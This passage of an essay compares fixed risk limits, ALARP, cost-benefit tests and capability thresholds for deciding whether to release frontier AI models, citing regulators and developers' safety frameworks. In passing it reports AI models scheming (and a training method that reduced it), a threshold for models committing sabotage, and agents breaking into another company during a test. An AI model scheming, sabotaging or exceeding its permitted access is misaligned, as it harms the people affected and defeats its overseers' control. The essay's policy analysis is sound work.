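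A limit on deaths does not cover hazard A, which causes only financial damage, so a regulator would have to set a separate limit for financial damage or convert it into deaths. At $10 million per death, the $500 million of damage counts as 50 deaths, and its chance of 1 in 5 is 1,000 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000. Hazard B exceeds the limit by the same factor because it has the same expected harm and the extended UK line keeps F × N constant. The cost-benefit rule also gives equal weight to hazards with equal expected harm. The two rules lead to different decisions about the release only because no benefit can make up for exceeding the limit.

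If the developer holds the model back instead of releasing it with the safeguard, it averts one expected death from hazard B but gives up $1.6 billion, after subtracting the safeguard's cost and the expected harm from hazard A. HSE acknowledges the criticism that fixed limits can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases and to safety gains at disproportionate cost. Defenders of the limit can reply that the people at risk never agreed to this trade-off, and that if they have a right to a certain level of protection, a gain for somebody else does not cancel it, however large.

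### How much one limit covers

A limit is easy to evade if it doesn't specify which risks to add together. Suppose a model has a 1 in 2 million chance per year of helping someone start a pandemic that kills 100,000 people, which is five times the limit set by the extended UK line. If the developer divides that risk evenly among ten pathogens and assesses each one separately, each has a 1 in 20 million chance and falls below the line.

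Stanley and colleagues describe a related problem in the chemical industry, where companies set limits for single accident scenarios. The published criteria are maximums for all hazards together, so the limit for a single scenario has to be stricter. The American rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). Koessler and colleagues recount that the regulator later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for the three combined, which left the total about the same.

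For AI, somebody would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each model, each developer or the whole industry. If ten developers each release a model at the limit of 1 in 10 million, the public faces a risk of about 1 in a million. HSE's criterion applies to everything one company does on one site, but a model used all over the world has no obvious equivalent of a site.

A risk limit also depends on the period it covers. American aviation guidance limits the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour, while nuclear regulators measure risk per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit AI companies because it fits their business cycle. They add that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a one-year limit could miss the harm they worry about most.

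### Proposals for AI

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The commitments allow the companies to define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, and do not require them to state any probabilities. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), work on such thresholds draws on international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints.

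Ziosi and colleagues observe that most developers have chosen to define their limits in terms of capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework at 0% on whether it states risk tolerance as a quantified severity and probability. The framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it gives no probability for any specific risk, so a reader can't tell how large a chance of such harm the company would accept.

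A developer could state such a limit in a safety case. Clymer, Gabrieli and others proposed in 2024 that the developer specify the catastrophes its system must not cause and then argue that the system is sufficiently unlikely to cause them. The sketch of a safety case by Buhl and colleagues also includes a figure of 1 in 10 million a year for an event with 1,000 or more deaths. That is 100 times stricter than the extended UK line and 100 times more lenient than the Dutch rule. Hazard B would exceed the sketch's figure 1,000-fold.

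Koessler and colleagues give the most careful argument about whether AI companies should use such figures. In favour, they point out that a risk threshold concerns the harm itself, whereas a threshold for capabilities or computing power may restrict harmless models. One risk threshold can apply to both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. (They concede that risk estimates alone would achieve this.) A threshold also obliges a company to act on its estimates, which it could otherwise ignore. And it leaves the choice of safeguards open, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly and nobody knows which safeguards will work best.

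Their main argument against a limit is that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for decisions to depend on them this heavily. They also discuss the objection that AI, like electricity, has countless uses that its makers can't foresee or be held responsible for. They take this seriously but think it only shows the need to specify which harms count. A limit is easiest to justify for single events that cause large-scale harm, when no other company further along the chain could be held responsible. People will also find it very hard to agree on an acceptable level of risk but, as with the value of a life, decisions imply an answer even when nobody states one.

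Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should for now "inform" decisions without determining them. They want companies to choose a risk threshold, model how a system could lead to harm, work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and test mainly for that capability. Letting thresholds only inform decisions is sensible given how poor the risk estimates are, but it gives up much of the appeal of a fixed limit. They would let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if the capability brings substantial benefits, so benefits would again affect the decision. They also suggest a stricter option, under which a company that exceeded the risk threshold would have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

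In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue for firmer limits and do not trust companies to set them alone. They summarise a University of California, Berkeley white paper that recommends thresholds for eight kinds of risk, ranging from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Governments, academics and civil society would help choose the thresholds, much as independent institutions decide how safe food and medicine must be.

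Newman and colleagues describe an intolerable-risk threshold as a measurable point at which specific dangerous scenarios "become possible". Taken literally, this is stricter than any limit in the table, since an event with a 1 in 100 trillion chance is still possible. Koessler and colleagues criticise companies for focusing on whether a harm is possible and neglecting how likely it is, because this can block models whose dangers other barriers would contain. The criticism will be less persuasive to anyone who thinks the likelihood can't be estimated.

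Both groups want a safety margin between the estimated risk and the limit, to allow for error. With a tenfold margin, a developer whose limit was 1 in 10 million would release a model only if the estimated risk was 1 in 100 million or less. Koessler and colleagues think the margin should be larger for harms that are more consequential and harder to reverse.

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a safety margin of this kind. Developers who sign the code define tiers for each systemic risk, decide in advance how they will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if it is. The margin must allow for tests that underestimate a model's abilities, later improvements in those abilities, and safeguards that fail. Developers write their own tiers, so the code requires each of them to have a limit but does not set a common one. They must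 define the tiers by capabilities, but estimates of risk are optional. Signing is voluntary, although the AI Act, as adopted, gave the European Commission the power to fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

### Whether the weighing only happens earlier

It is hard to see how anyone could choose a limit without considering benefits and costs, since a limit of zero would rule out every useful technology. Koessler and colleagues discuss HSE's advice to disregard benefits above the limit in a footnote. They take the advice to apply to people using a threshold, and say that those who define it should always consider benefits. If they are right, a fixed limit results from an earlier cost-benefit judgement, and its defenders cannot claim to have avoided making one.

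The history of the limits supports this. HSE based its figure for 50 deaths on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after some improvements ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable. They presumably took the value of the installations into account. HSE is also stricter about new housing near chemical plants, where it advises against significant developments if the individual risk is above 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of its general limit for the public. One reason is that refusing permission for a new development costs little compared with making an existing one safer. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators used company revenues to estimate how much benefit should outweigh the risk of one death, and took the ratio from aviation.

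Costs and benefits do influence the limit, but it matters when they do. People who set a limit for all future models do not know which company will exceed it or how much money will be at stake, so they have less reason to favour a particular answer. They can also consult the people at risk, which is hardly possible in the weeks before a launch. Once the limit exists, a developer who wants an exception has to argue openly for changing a rule that applies to everyone. Courts and constitutions rely on the same idea, and a speed limit is still useful even if the people who set it considered journey times.

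I find this reply convincing only for limits that the developer cannot change alone. A company that writes its own limit knows roughly what it plans to build, and can raise the limit when a model approaches it. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to define thresholds, since the harm falls on people outside the company. A regulator can also relax a limit under pressure, but it has to do so in public and has no product to sell.

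A limit set in advance can also become outdated. Suppose the model in the example could prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill a million people. A limit the regulator chose with chatbots in mind would still forbid its release. HSE allows exceptions for exceptional reasons, which seems wise, but developers are likely to believe that their own reasons are exceptional. An exception is less dangerous if someone other than the developer has to grant it and explain why.

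Another weakness of a fixed limit is that it gives developers no reason to reduce a risk that is already below it. If a stronger safeguard brought the chance of hazard B down to 1 in 11 million, the developer could release the model without adding another safeguard, even one that cost only $1,000 and halved the remaining risk.

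## Reducing risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate

British safety law requires employers to keep reducing a risk, even one already below a limit, until the next safeguard would cost far more than it is worth. This standard is known as ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". If the chance of hazard B were 1 in 11 million, its expected harm would be about $91,000 a year, and halving it would be worth about $45,000. Under ALARP, the developer would have to buy the $1,000 safeguard that it could leave out under a fixed limit.

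### How the test works

British regulators usually combine ALARP with an upper and a lower limit, which together create three regions of risk:

1. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce it. The operator has to bring it down or stop the activity.
2. Between the limits, the operator must adopt every further safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.
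3. Below the lower limit, the risk is broadly acceptable, and regulators don't usually ask for more.

Cost then affects only what the operator must do about a risk in the middle region. Koessler and colleagues note that it does not affect how much risk is acceptable.

According to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the legal duty to reduce risk applies in all three regions, and the limits mainly determine how much attention a risk gets from the regulator. An operator can therefore break the law by omitting a cheap safeguard, even if the risk is already broadly acceptable. A risk can also remain unacceptable after the operator has done everything reasonably practicable.

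Inspectors ask what more the operator could do to reduce the risk, and why it shouldn't do so. ONR expects operators to start with the safest option and to consider partial measures and combinations. The starting point matters because the operator then has to justify each safeguard it leaves out, instead of justifying each one it adds to the cheapest design.

For most familiar risks, nuclear operators don't need to calculate whether the cost of a control is grossly disproportionate. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts "relevant good practice", meaning controls that normally make a similar risk as low as reasonably practicable. These controls have to be good enough, not the best available. In novel situations, good practice is only the starting point for a more detailed argument. Developers of frontier AI have few settled practices to copy, so they would have to justify their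 decisions by comparing costs and risks more often than nuclear operators do.

### From a coal mine to a nuclear inquiry

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. According to CASCAIDr's 2017 summary, the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of such roads. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable".

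In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith described a computation that weighed a risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The mine owner met its burden of proof if it showed that the two were grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. Two years earlier, Judge Hand had also compared the burden of a precaution with the expected harm, but he gave safety no extra weight, whereas Asquith's test can require a precaution even when its burden exceeds the expected harm.

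The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 similarly requires employers in general to protect their workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The three regions came later, and are the regulators' policy rather than a legal duty like ALARP. Sir Frank Layfield, the inspector for the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE first did so in 1988, in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, and extended the approach to all industries in 2001.

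Critics dispute how far *Edwards* can be relied on. The trade magazine SHP points out that it was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 Act. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a judgment in a later case, *Baker v Quantum*, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". On that view, the Act requires what is reasonably practicable, and "gross" is an addition. British regulators still use the test.

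### Disproportion factors

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft from the association of British pipeline operators that summarises HSE's view, expresses the test as a ratio. The operator can leave out a safeguard if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The operator must buy a safeguard unless its cost exceeds its benefit multiplied by a set factor. The benefit is the value of the harm the safeguard averts. A factor of 1 would give the cost-benefit rule, and a higher factor gives more weight to safety. With a factor of 3, the operator must buy a safeguard that costs up to three times its benefit.

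The usual ratios come from evidence that John Locke, a former head of HSE, gave to the Sizewell B inquiry. He suggested up to 3 for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, about 2 when the risk is low and about 10 when it is higher. HSE treats these as rules of thumb in its guidance for inspectors. It has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors count. But HSE's guidance says the ratio should rise with both the risk to each individual and the severity of a major accident.

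A factor above 1 needs justification because it makes the operator spend more on safety than the analyst estimates the safety is worth. One justification is that the operator keeps the savings while other people bear the risk. Another is that the operator usually supplies the estimates and has reason to exaggerate the cost and understate the harm, and a high factor allows for that bias. But HSE already expects cautious assumptions and a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the result changes when the inputs do. An analyst who uses pessimistic estimates and then multiplies the benefit by 10 may be counting the same caution twice.

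HSE's guidance also discounts future costs at 3.5% a year but future health and safety benefits at an effective 1.5%, because people value safety more as they become richer. A death averted ten years from now therefore counts for about 86% as much as one averted today, compared with 71% at the 3.5% rate. This could matter for a safeguard against a biological weapon that would take years to build.

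### The example under ALARP

Under the UK line for societal risk, the cost test doesn't apply to hazard B, because the hazard is too likely even with the safeguard. Suppose instead that a regulator allowed an event that kills 100,000 people a chance of up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and considered anything below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Hazard B would then be in the middle region both with and without the safeguard.

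The safeguard costs $300 million and averts $90 million of expected harm, a ratio of about 3.3. Whether the developer has to buy it depends on how high that ratio must be before the cost counts as grossly disproportionate.

| Disproportion factor | Most the developer must pay to avert $90 million of harm | $300 million safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | Not required |
| 2 | $180 million | Not required |
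| 3 | $270 million | Not required |
| 10 | $900 million | Required |

Locke's figures don't determine which factor to use. If the danger from hazard B is spread over everyone alive, each person's risk is tiny, which suggests a factor of 2, but the possible death toll is enormous, which suggests 10. HSE wants operators to consider both individual risk and the death toll, but does not explain how to combine them when they suggest different factors. A factor of 10 seems more appropriate here, since the number of deaths is the main reason anyone worries about hazard B.

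A sensitivity analysis also shows that the verdict is much less secure with a factor of 3 than with a factor of 10. With a factor of 3, the developer would have to buy the safeguard if the chance of hazard B were 1 in 9,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to buy it unless the chance were below 1 in 30,000.

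Holding the model back could count as a further safeguard. Compared with releasing it with the first safeguard, this would give up $2 billion of benefit, save $300 million and avert the remaining $110 million of expected harm. The net sacrifice of $1.7 billion is more than 15 times the harm averted, so ALARP would not require holding the model back even with a factor of 10. With that factor, the developer would therefore release the model with the first safeguard. The cost-benefit rule favoured releasing it without the safeguard, and the fixed limit ruled out release.

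### Infinite severity

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want AI developers to adopt more methods from established safety-critical industries. They consider a model with even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of which "would appear to be infinite" in an ordinary risk assessment. They think ALARP (reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable") eases this problem, because a developer might choose to release the model anyway if the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

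ALARP does not seem able to do this by itself. If the severity is infinite, any safeguard that makes the catastrophe even slightly less likely has an infinite benefit. No finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to that, whatever disproportion factor is used, so the developer would have to keep adding safeguards for ever.

Even a qualitative ALARP judgement implies limits on the value placed on preventing a harm. Defenders could argue that ALARP is mainly a matter of judgement, and ONR describes it as primarily qualitative and does not expect a cost-benefit analysis in most cases. But suppose a developer rejects a $1 billion safeguard that would reduce the chance of human extinction by 1 in a million, and calls the cost grossly disproportionate at a factor of 10. The developer is then valuing the prevention of extinction at less than $100 trillion, or $12,500 for each person alive. At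 the example's $10 million per death, that value would be $80 quadrillion, and the developer would have to pay up to $800 billion for the same safeguard.

A finite value therefore solves the problem that Feakins and colleagues describe, and the developer has to choose one before ALARP can help. Without one, the developer could still stop adding safeguards if it knew of nothing else that would reduce the risk. That would show that it had done what it could, but not that it should release the model. The release decision has to depend on the upper limit, and a chance of extinction large enough to worry about would presumably exceed any limit that a regulator would set. The developer could not then use the cost test to justify release, since ONR does not allow cost-benefit analysis to justify intolerable risks.

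### Reducing risk before release

Feakins and colleagues make a better argument for ALARP when they object that existing safety cases for frontier AI mostly defend the release of a finished model. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to show in the same way how they reduced risk during training, at release and afterwards.

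The cost of a safeguard depends on when the developer considers it, so timing can change the result of the ALARP test. Removing hazardous material from the training data might be affordable before training but grossly disproportionate afterwards, when it would mean retraining the model. A developer who first applies the test just before release could honestly find that waiting has made many good safeguards too expensive. A regulator could prevent this by asking what was reasonably practicable at each stage.

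Their example is a developer trying to prevent a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Some harmful answers still get through, so it adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before answering. The human feedback may also make the model more sycophantic, and the developer has to decide whether to accept this. The comparison should include this side effect, since ONR expects operators to consider whether a safeguard creates new risks.

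OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may accept the rest as residual risk. Under ALARP, the developer would first have to find out what a further reduction would cost. If it would cost little, the developer would have to make it, however large the improvement so far.

### Proportion in the BIG argument

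Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) ask for something close to ALARP in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, where BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. They want risk reduction to be proportionate, so that developers do not unjustifiably sacrifice values such as fairness and human autonomy for safety. Habli also co-wrote the other paper, with Feakins and Morgan, so the two proposals are not independent support for the approach.

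One of their cases shows what a proportionate reduction might look like. Researchers trained a model to recommend sepsis treatment, including doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden large change in dose can harm the patient, and the model recommended such changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers reduced the model's rate to 8% by changing its inputs and adding a penalty for large changes during training. The penalty made the model less flexible, and someone had to choose its strength. Under ALARP, the researchers would have to explain why they stopped at 8%, perhaps by showing that a stronger penalty would prevent too many changes that patients need.

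Under ALARP, a developer can reduce a risk until the cost of the next safeguard is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, and still impose the remaining risk on people who gain nothing. In the BIG argument, Habli and colleagues therefore also require a separate argument that benefits and tolerable residual risks are shared equitably, and that no group bears only risk. This is hard to show for hazard B, whose victims might never have used the model. The requirement would rule out some releases that pass the cost test, unless the developer could show that those people benefit in some other way.

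### What counts as a cost

Asquith's "money, time or trouble" fits AI safeguards well. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested filters that Anthropic had trained to screen questions and answers for dangerous content. An improved version of the filters made the model wrongly refuse an extra 0.38% of real user traffic and increased the computing needed to run it by 23.7%. If running a model cost $500 million a year, the extra computing would add almost $120 million. The developer can find this figure in its accounts, but how much the refusals matter depends on what people were asking for.

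UK guidance would also leave out some of the losses caused by the refusals. ONR counts the operator's costs, including lost profit, but not sacrifices outside the operator's business. If a student cannot get a harmless question answered, this approach would count a loss only if the student stopped paying the developer. Counting only the operator's costs is reasonable for a valve in a power station, because the operator pays for it. It works less well for safeguards that mainly burden users, and an AI regulator would probably want to count users' losses as well.

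In the example, the release was easily excused when everyone's benefits counted, but excluding users' benefits could change the decision. Suppose the developer keeps $1 billion of the $2 billion benefit and its customers get the rest. Holding back a model that already has the safeguard would then cost the developer $700 million, because it would lose the $1 billion but save the $300 million. That is about six times the $110 million of expected harm averted, so the release would no longer be excused if the factor were 10.

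The guidance is stricter about exaggerated costs. If a power station has to shut down for maintenance anyway, only the extra downtime for the safeguard counts as a sacrifice. Similarly, if safety tests take six weeks but the product still needs four weeks of other work, the tests delay the launch by only two weeks. ONR also ignores whether the operator can afford a measure and holds operators of every size to the same standard. Under the same rule, a small AI company could not justify leaving out a safeguard by saying it lacked the money.

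Competition is harder to deal with, because if lost profit counts as a cost, then losing customers to a rival during a delay seems to count too. A closer race between developers makes each week of testing more expensive, which makes it easier to call the delay grossly disproportionate. A rule that applied the same delay to all developers would remove much of this cost, but no single developer can impose one.

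### "As far as technically feasible"

The EU AI Act treats cost differently. Article 9 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire, and requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". Providers must then control the risks they cannot eliminate and give the system's users the information they need. The Act, as quoted by Koessler and colleagues, also requires that the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable".

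Taken literally, the design requirement has no cost test. If Article 9 applied to the model in the example, and the safeguard were a change to the model's design, the developer would have to adopt it because it is feasible, whether it cost $300 million or $3 billion. In *Edwards*, the court distinguished what is reasonably practicable from what is physically possible, and "technically feasible" is much closer to "physically possible". The developer would still have to judge whether the remaining 1 in 100,000 chance was acceptable, with no figure or cost ratio as a guide.

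Other parts of the Act soften this. Article 9 covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or development, or by providing technical information, which leaves some room to consider cost. Separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk require measures to be "proportionate to the risks".

The European Commission's draft AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that a narrow reading of this requirement would be unworkable and would not produce proportionate burdens or trustworthy AI. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which left room to consider what was reasonable and to weigh costs against benefits. They drew on negligence law and European rules for medical devices to explain what reasonableness would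 involve.

Their objection still applies to "technically feasible", because a developer can nearly always run one more test or add one more filter. Nobody can fully obey such a rule, so the real decision falls to whoever enforces it. But a reasonableness standard can also be too weak. If it means ordinary negligence, the disproportion factor is 1, and the developer in the example does not have to buy the safeguard. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators to provide detailed guidance or be involved in the judgement, rather than leaving it to providers alone. They also want meaningful input from the people affected, who might well demand a factor higher than 1.

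### Vagueness

ALARP makes it hard to know in advance whether a release is legal. On the same facts, the developer in the example may or may not have to spend $300 million, depending on a factor that no law specifies. A UK government paper on ALARP in the nuclear industry reports that companies sometimes find it hard to determine what the standard requires and to prove that they have met it. This uncertainty can add cost and delay.

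A regulator could publish a disproportion factor for each class of harm and still let developers choose their safeguards. Defenders of leaving the factor uncertain usually reply that the standard is meant to be flexible. Like a fixed limit, ALARP leaves the choice of safeguards open, and it also requires a new safeguard once it becomes cheap enough. The government paper also describes the freedom to show compliance in different ways as an advantage. This flexibility is a good reason not to prescribe particular safeguards, but it does not explain why the factor should be uncertain.

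In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear power. It planned to consult by the summer and finalise any changes before the end of 2026, while maintaining the existing level of protection.

Vagueness is also less harmful in the nuclear industry than it would be in AI. A nuclear operator knows what similar plants do, and an independent regulator examines its reasoning. An AI developer that adopted ALARP voluntarily would itself choose the disproportion factor, estimate the risk, price the safeguard and decide whether it had passed. *Edwards* put the burden of proof on the mine owner, but a burden of proof only works if someone else judges whether it has been met.

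### Excessive caution

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, concludes that the application of ALARP has become "overly stringent" and sometimes pushes operators to keep reducing risks even when the benefits are negligible. Other critics make the opposite complaint, that a cost test is too lenient on operators. The taskforce blames unclear guidance and a risk-averse culture among both regulators and operators, who have concentrated on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable".

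The UK government agrees and gives radiation doses as an example. ONR's guidance sets a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public dose from nuclear sites, while the average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government says this leads regulators to impose expensive upgrades that have no health benefit.

A defender of ALARP can answer that the test never requires an upgrade with no benefit, whatever the disproportion factor, so the regulators must have applied it badly. The taskforce partly accepts this, since it criticises the "inappropriate application" of the principles, but it also wants to change the test. Burges Salmon reports that it recommended asking whether a measure is proportionate to the level of risk, not whether it is grossly disproportionate. If "proportionate" means a factor close to 1, the operator would no longer have to spend more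 than the expected harm is worth. If cautious people regularly misapply a standard, it has a practical defect, but clearer guidance might fix that without removing the extra weight on safety.

The same ratchet probably does not apply to AI. Nuclear operators have been reducing their risks for decades, so the safeguards they have not yet adopted are often expensive and would achieve little. Frontier AI developers started much more recently, and some useful safeguards are probably still cheap. The danger of excessive caution would grow as developers ran out of cheap safeguards, particularly if regulators kept asking for more after the risk had fallen below the lower limit.

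The more serious problem for AI is that an ALARP assessment can leave out what the public loses when a safeguard delays a project. The taskforce estimates that one reactor at the Hinkley Point C power station could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* explains that regulators cannot take this into account in individual decisions, so they underestimate the harm of delaying the reactor. An AI regulator with the same rule would leave out the harm of withholding a useful model. The UK government plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth. Giving an AI regulator a similar power would make the comparison more complete, but it would also give developers a reason to argue that every delay threatens growth or national security.

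## Acting on capability thresholds and comparing with other developers

The cost-benefit rule, the fixed limit and ALARP all depend on an estimate of how likely the harm is, but AI companies mostly decide without one. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt, and test whether a new model has reached them. One common threshold is the ability to give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A developer whose model has this ability must add safeguards, whether it puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million.

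Developers act on capability thresholds mainly because they can test what a model is able to do, but nobody can test how likely a catastrophe is. They also argue that a release decision should take other developers' models into account, because one company's restraint may not lower the total risk if its competitors carry on.

### What a test can establish

To test whether a model could help with weapons, a developer can give it laboratory problems and compare its answers with an expert's. To test for cyberattacks, the developer can ask the model to break into a practice network. The developer can repeat both tests on the next model and let outsiders check the results. The probability of harm also depends on factors that no test of the model measures: how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them would use this model, and how often they would fail for other reasons.

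Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has four thresholds:

1. The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
2. The model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
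3. An organisation relies on the model so heavily, and gives it so much access, that the model could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
4. The model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

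Suppose hazard B in the invented example is a biological attack, and tests show that the model can give the kind of help described in Anthropic's first threshold. Under a strict capability rule, the developer must add the safeguard regardless of its $300 million price or the $2 billion benefit. If the tests don't show this capability, the developer can leave the safeguard out. ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10 also requires the safeguard when the model has the capability. But the capability rule would still require it if the chance of an attack were only 1 in 10 million, when the $300 million safeguard would avert just $90,000 of expected harm.

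The rule only postpones the question of probability. Once a model passes the first threshold, Anthropic wants a developer to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. That is a claim about probability, even if the developer gives no figure. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, and setting it at an undergraduate degree makes sense only if people with that much training are numerous and dangerous enough to matter.

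### Severity as an entry filter

The cost-benefit rule multiplies severity by probability, but in the companies' frameworks severity mostly determines which hazards are covered. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The company's other policies cover lesser harms.

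California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a much lower threshold. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same two figures.

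An accident that killed 500 people would therefore count as catastrophic under California's SB 53 but fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Anthropic uses no figure in its own policy. It reserves "catastrophic risk" for the worst potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses SB 53's definition in a separate compliance document.

Hazard A, which would cause $500 million of damage, fails all of these filters, although its expected harm equals hazard B's. Ignoring it can reasonably be defended, because a company can pay for that much damage, withdraw the product and learn from the mistake, and ordinary liability law gives it a reason to. But a filter applied to one incident at a time doesn't account for the number of such hazards. Twenty hazards like A would have a combined expected harm of $2 billion, as much as the whole benefit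 of the release, and the assessment would include none of them.

### Where the frameworks put each judgement

The table compares five frameworks. It uses the 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. For Meta, it uses the Frontier AI Framework, which preceded the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

| Framework | Probability | Severity | Mitigation cost | Benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
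| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Risk below "acceptable levels", with no figure | Entry filter | No role | No role | A rule: no training or deployment without adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | In words, for each threat | Entry filter | Compared with a competitor's cost | Must justify the risk | Discretion of two executives |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Harm must be plausible, with no figure | Entry filter, with figures | No cost test | No role | A rule that requires safeguards, with executives judging whether they are sufficient |
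| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | In words, in a safety case | Entry filter | Loosely balanced against risk | Loosely balanced against risk | A company body judges the safety case |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Whether the model would uniquely enable a listed scenario | Entry filter | No cost test | Considered alongside risk | A set response for each level of risk, with senior staff deciding |

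None of the five gives a probability of harm above which the company will refuse to release a model. Where there is a rule, it sets when safeguards are needed, and people in the company decide whether they are good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to the public. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. OpenAI also wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

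Developers' frameworks barely mention mitigation cost, but it clearly affects their decisions. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI began rewriting its framework after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and that its new monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer requirements slow down releases. Its 2025 framework has no test for when a safeguard is too costly, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have accepted an overhead of 40%.

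*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Hardly any company stated its risk tolerance as a quantity, named a capability at which it would pause development, or described a systematic search for unknown risks.

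These scores are based on documents, and a company could behave more or less carefully than its framework requires. A developer that thinks probabilities of catastrophe are meaningless will lose marks for leaving them out. The finding on risk tolerance is still damaging, because a company can state a tolerance in advance even if it can only estimate the risk roughly. SaferAI's work came out before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which moved further from a fixed standard.

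### Thresholds that are hard to see

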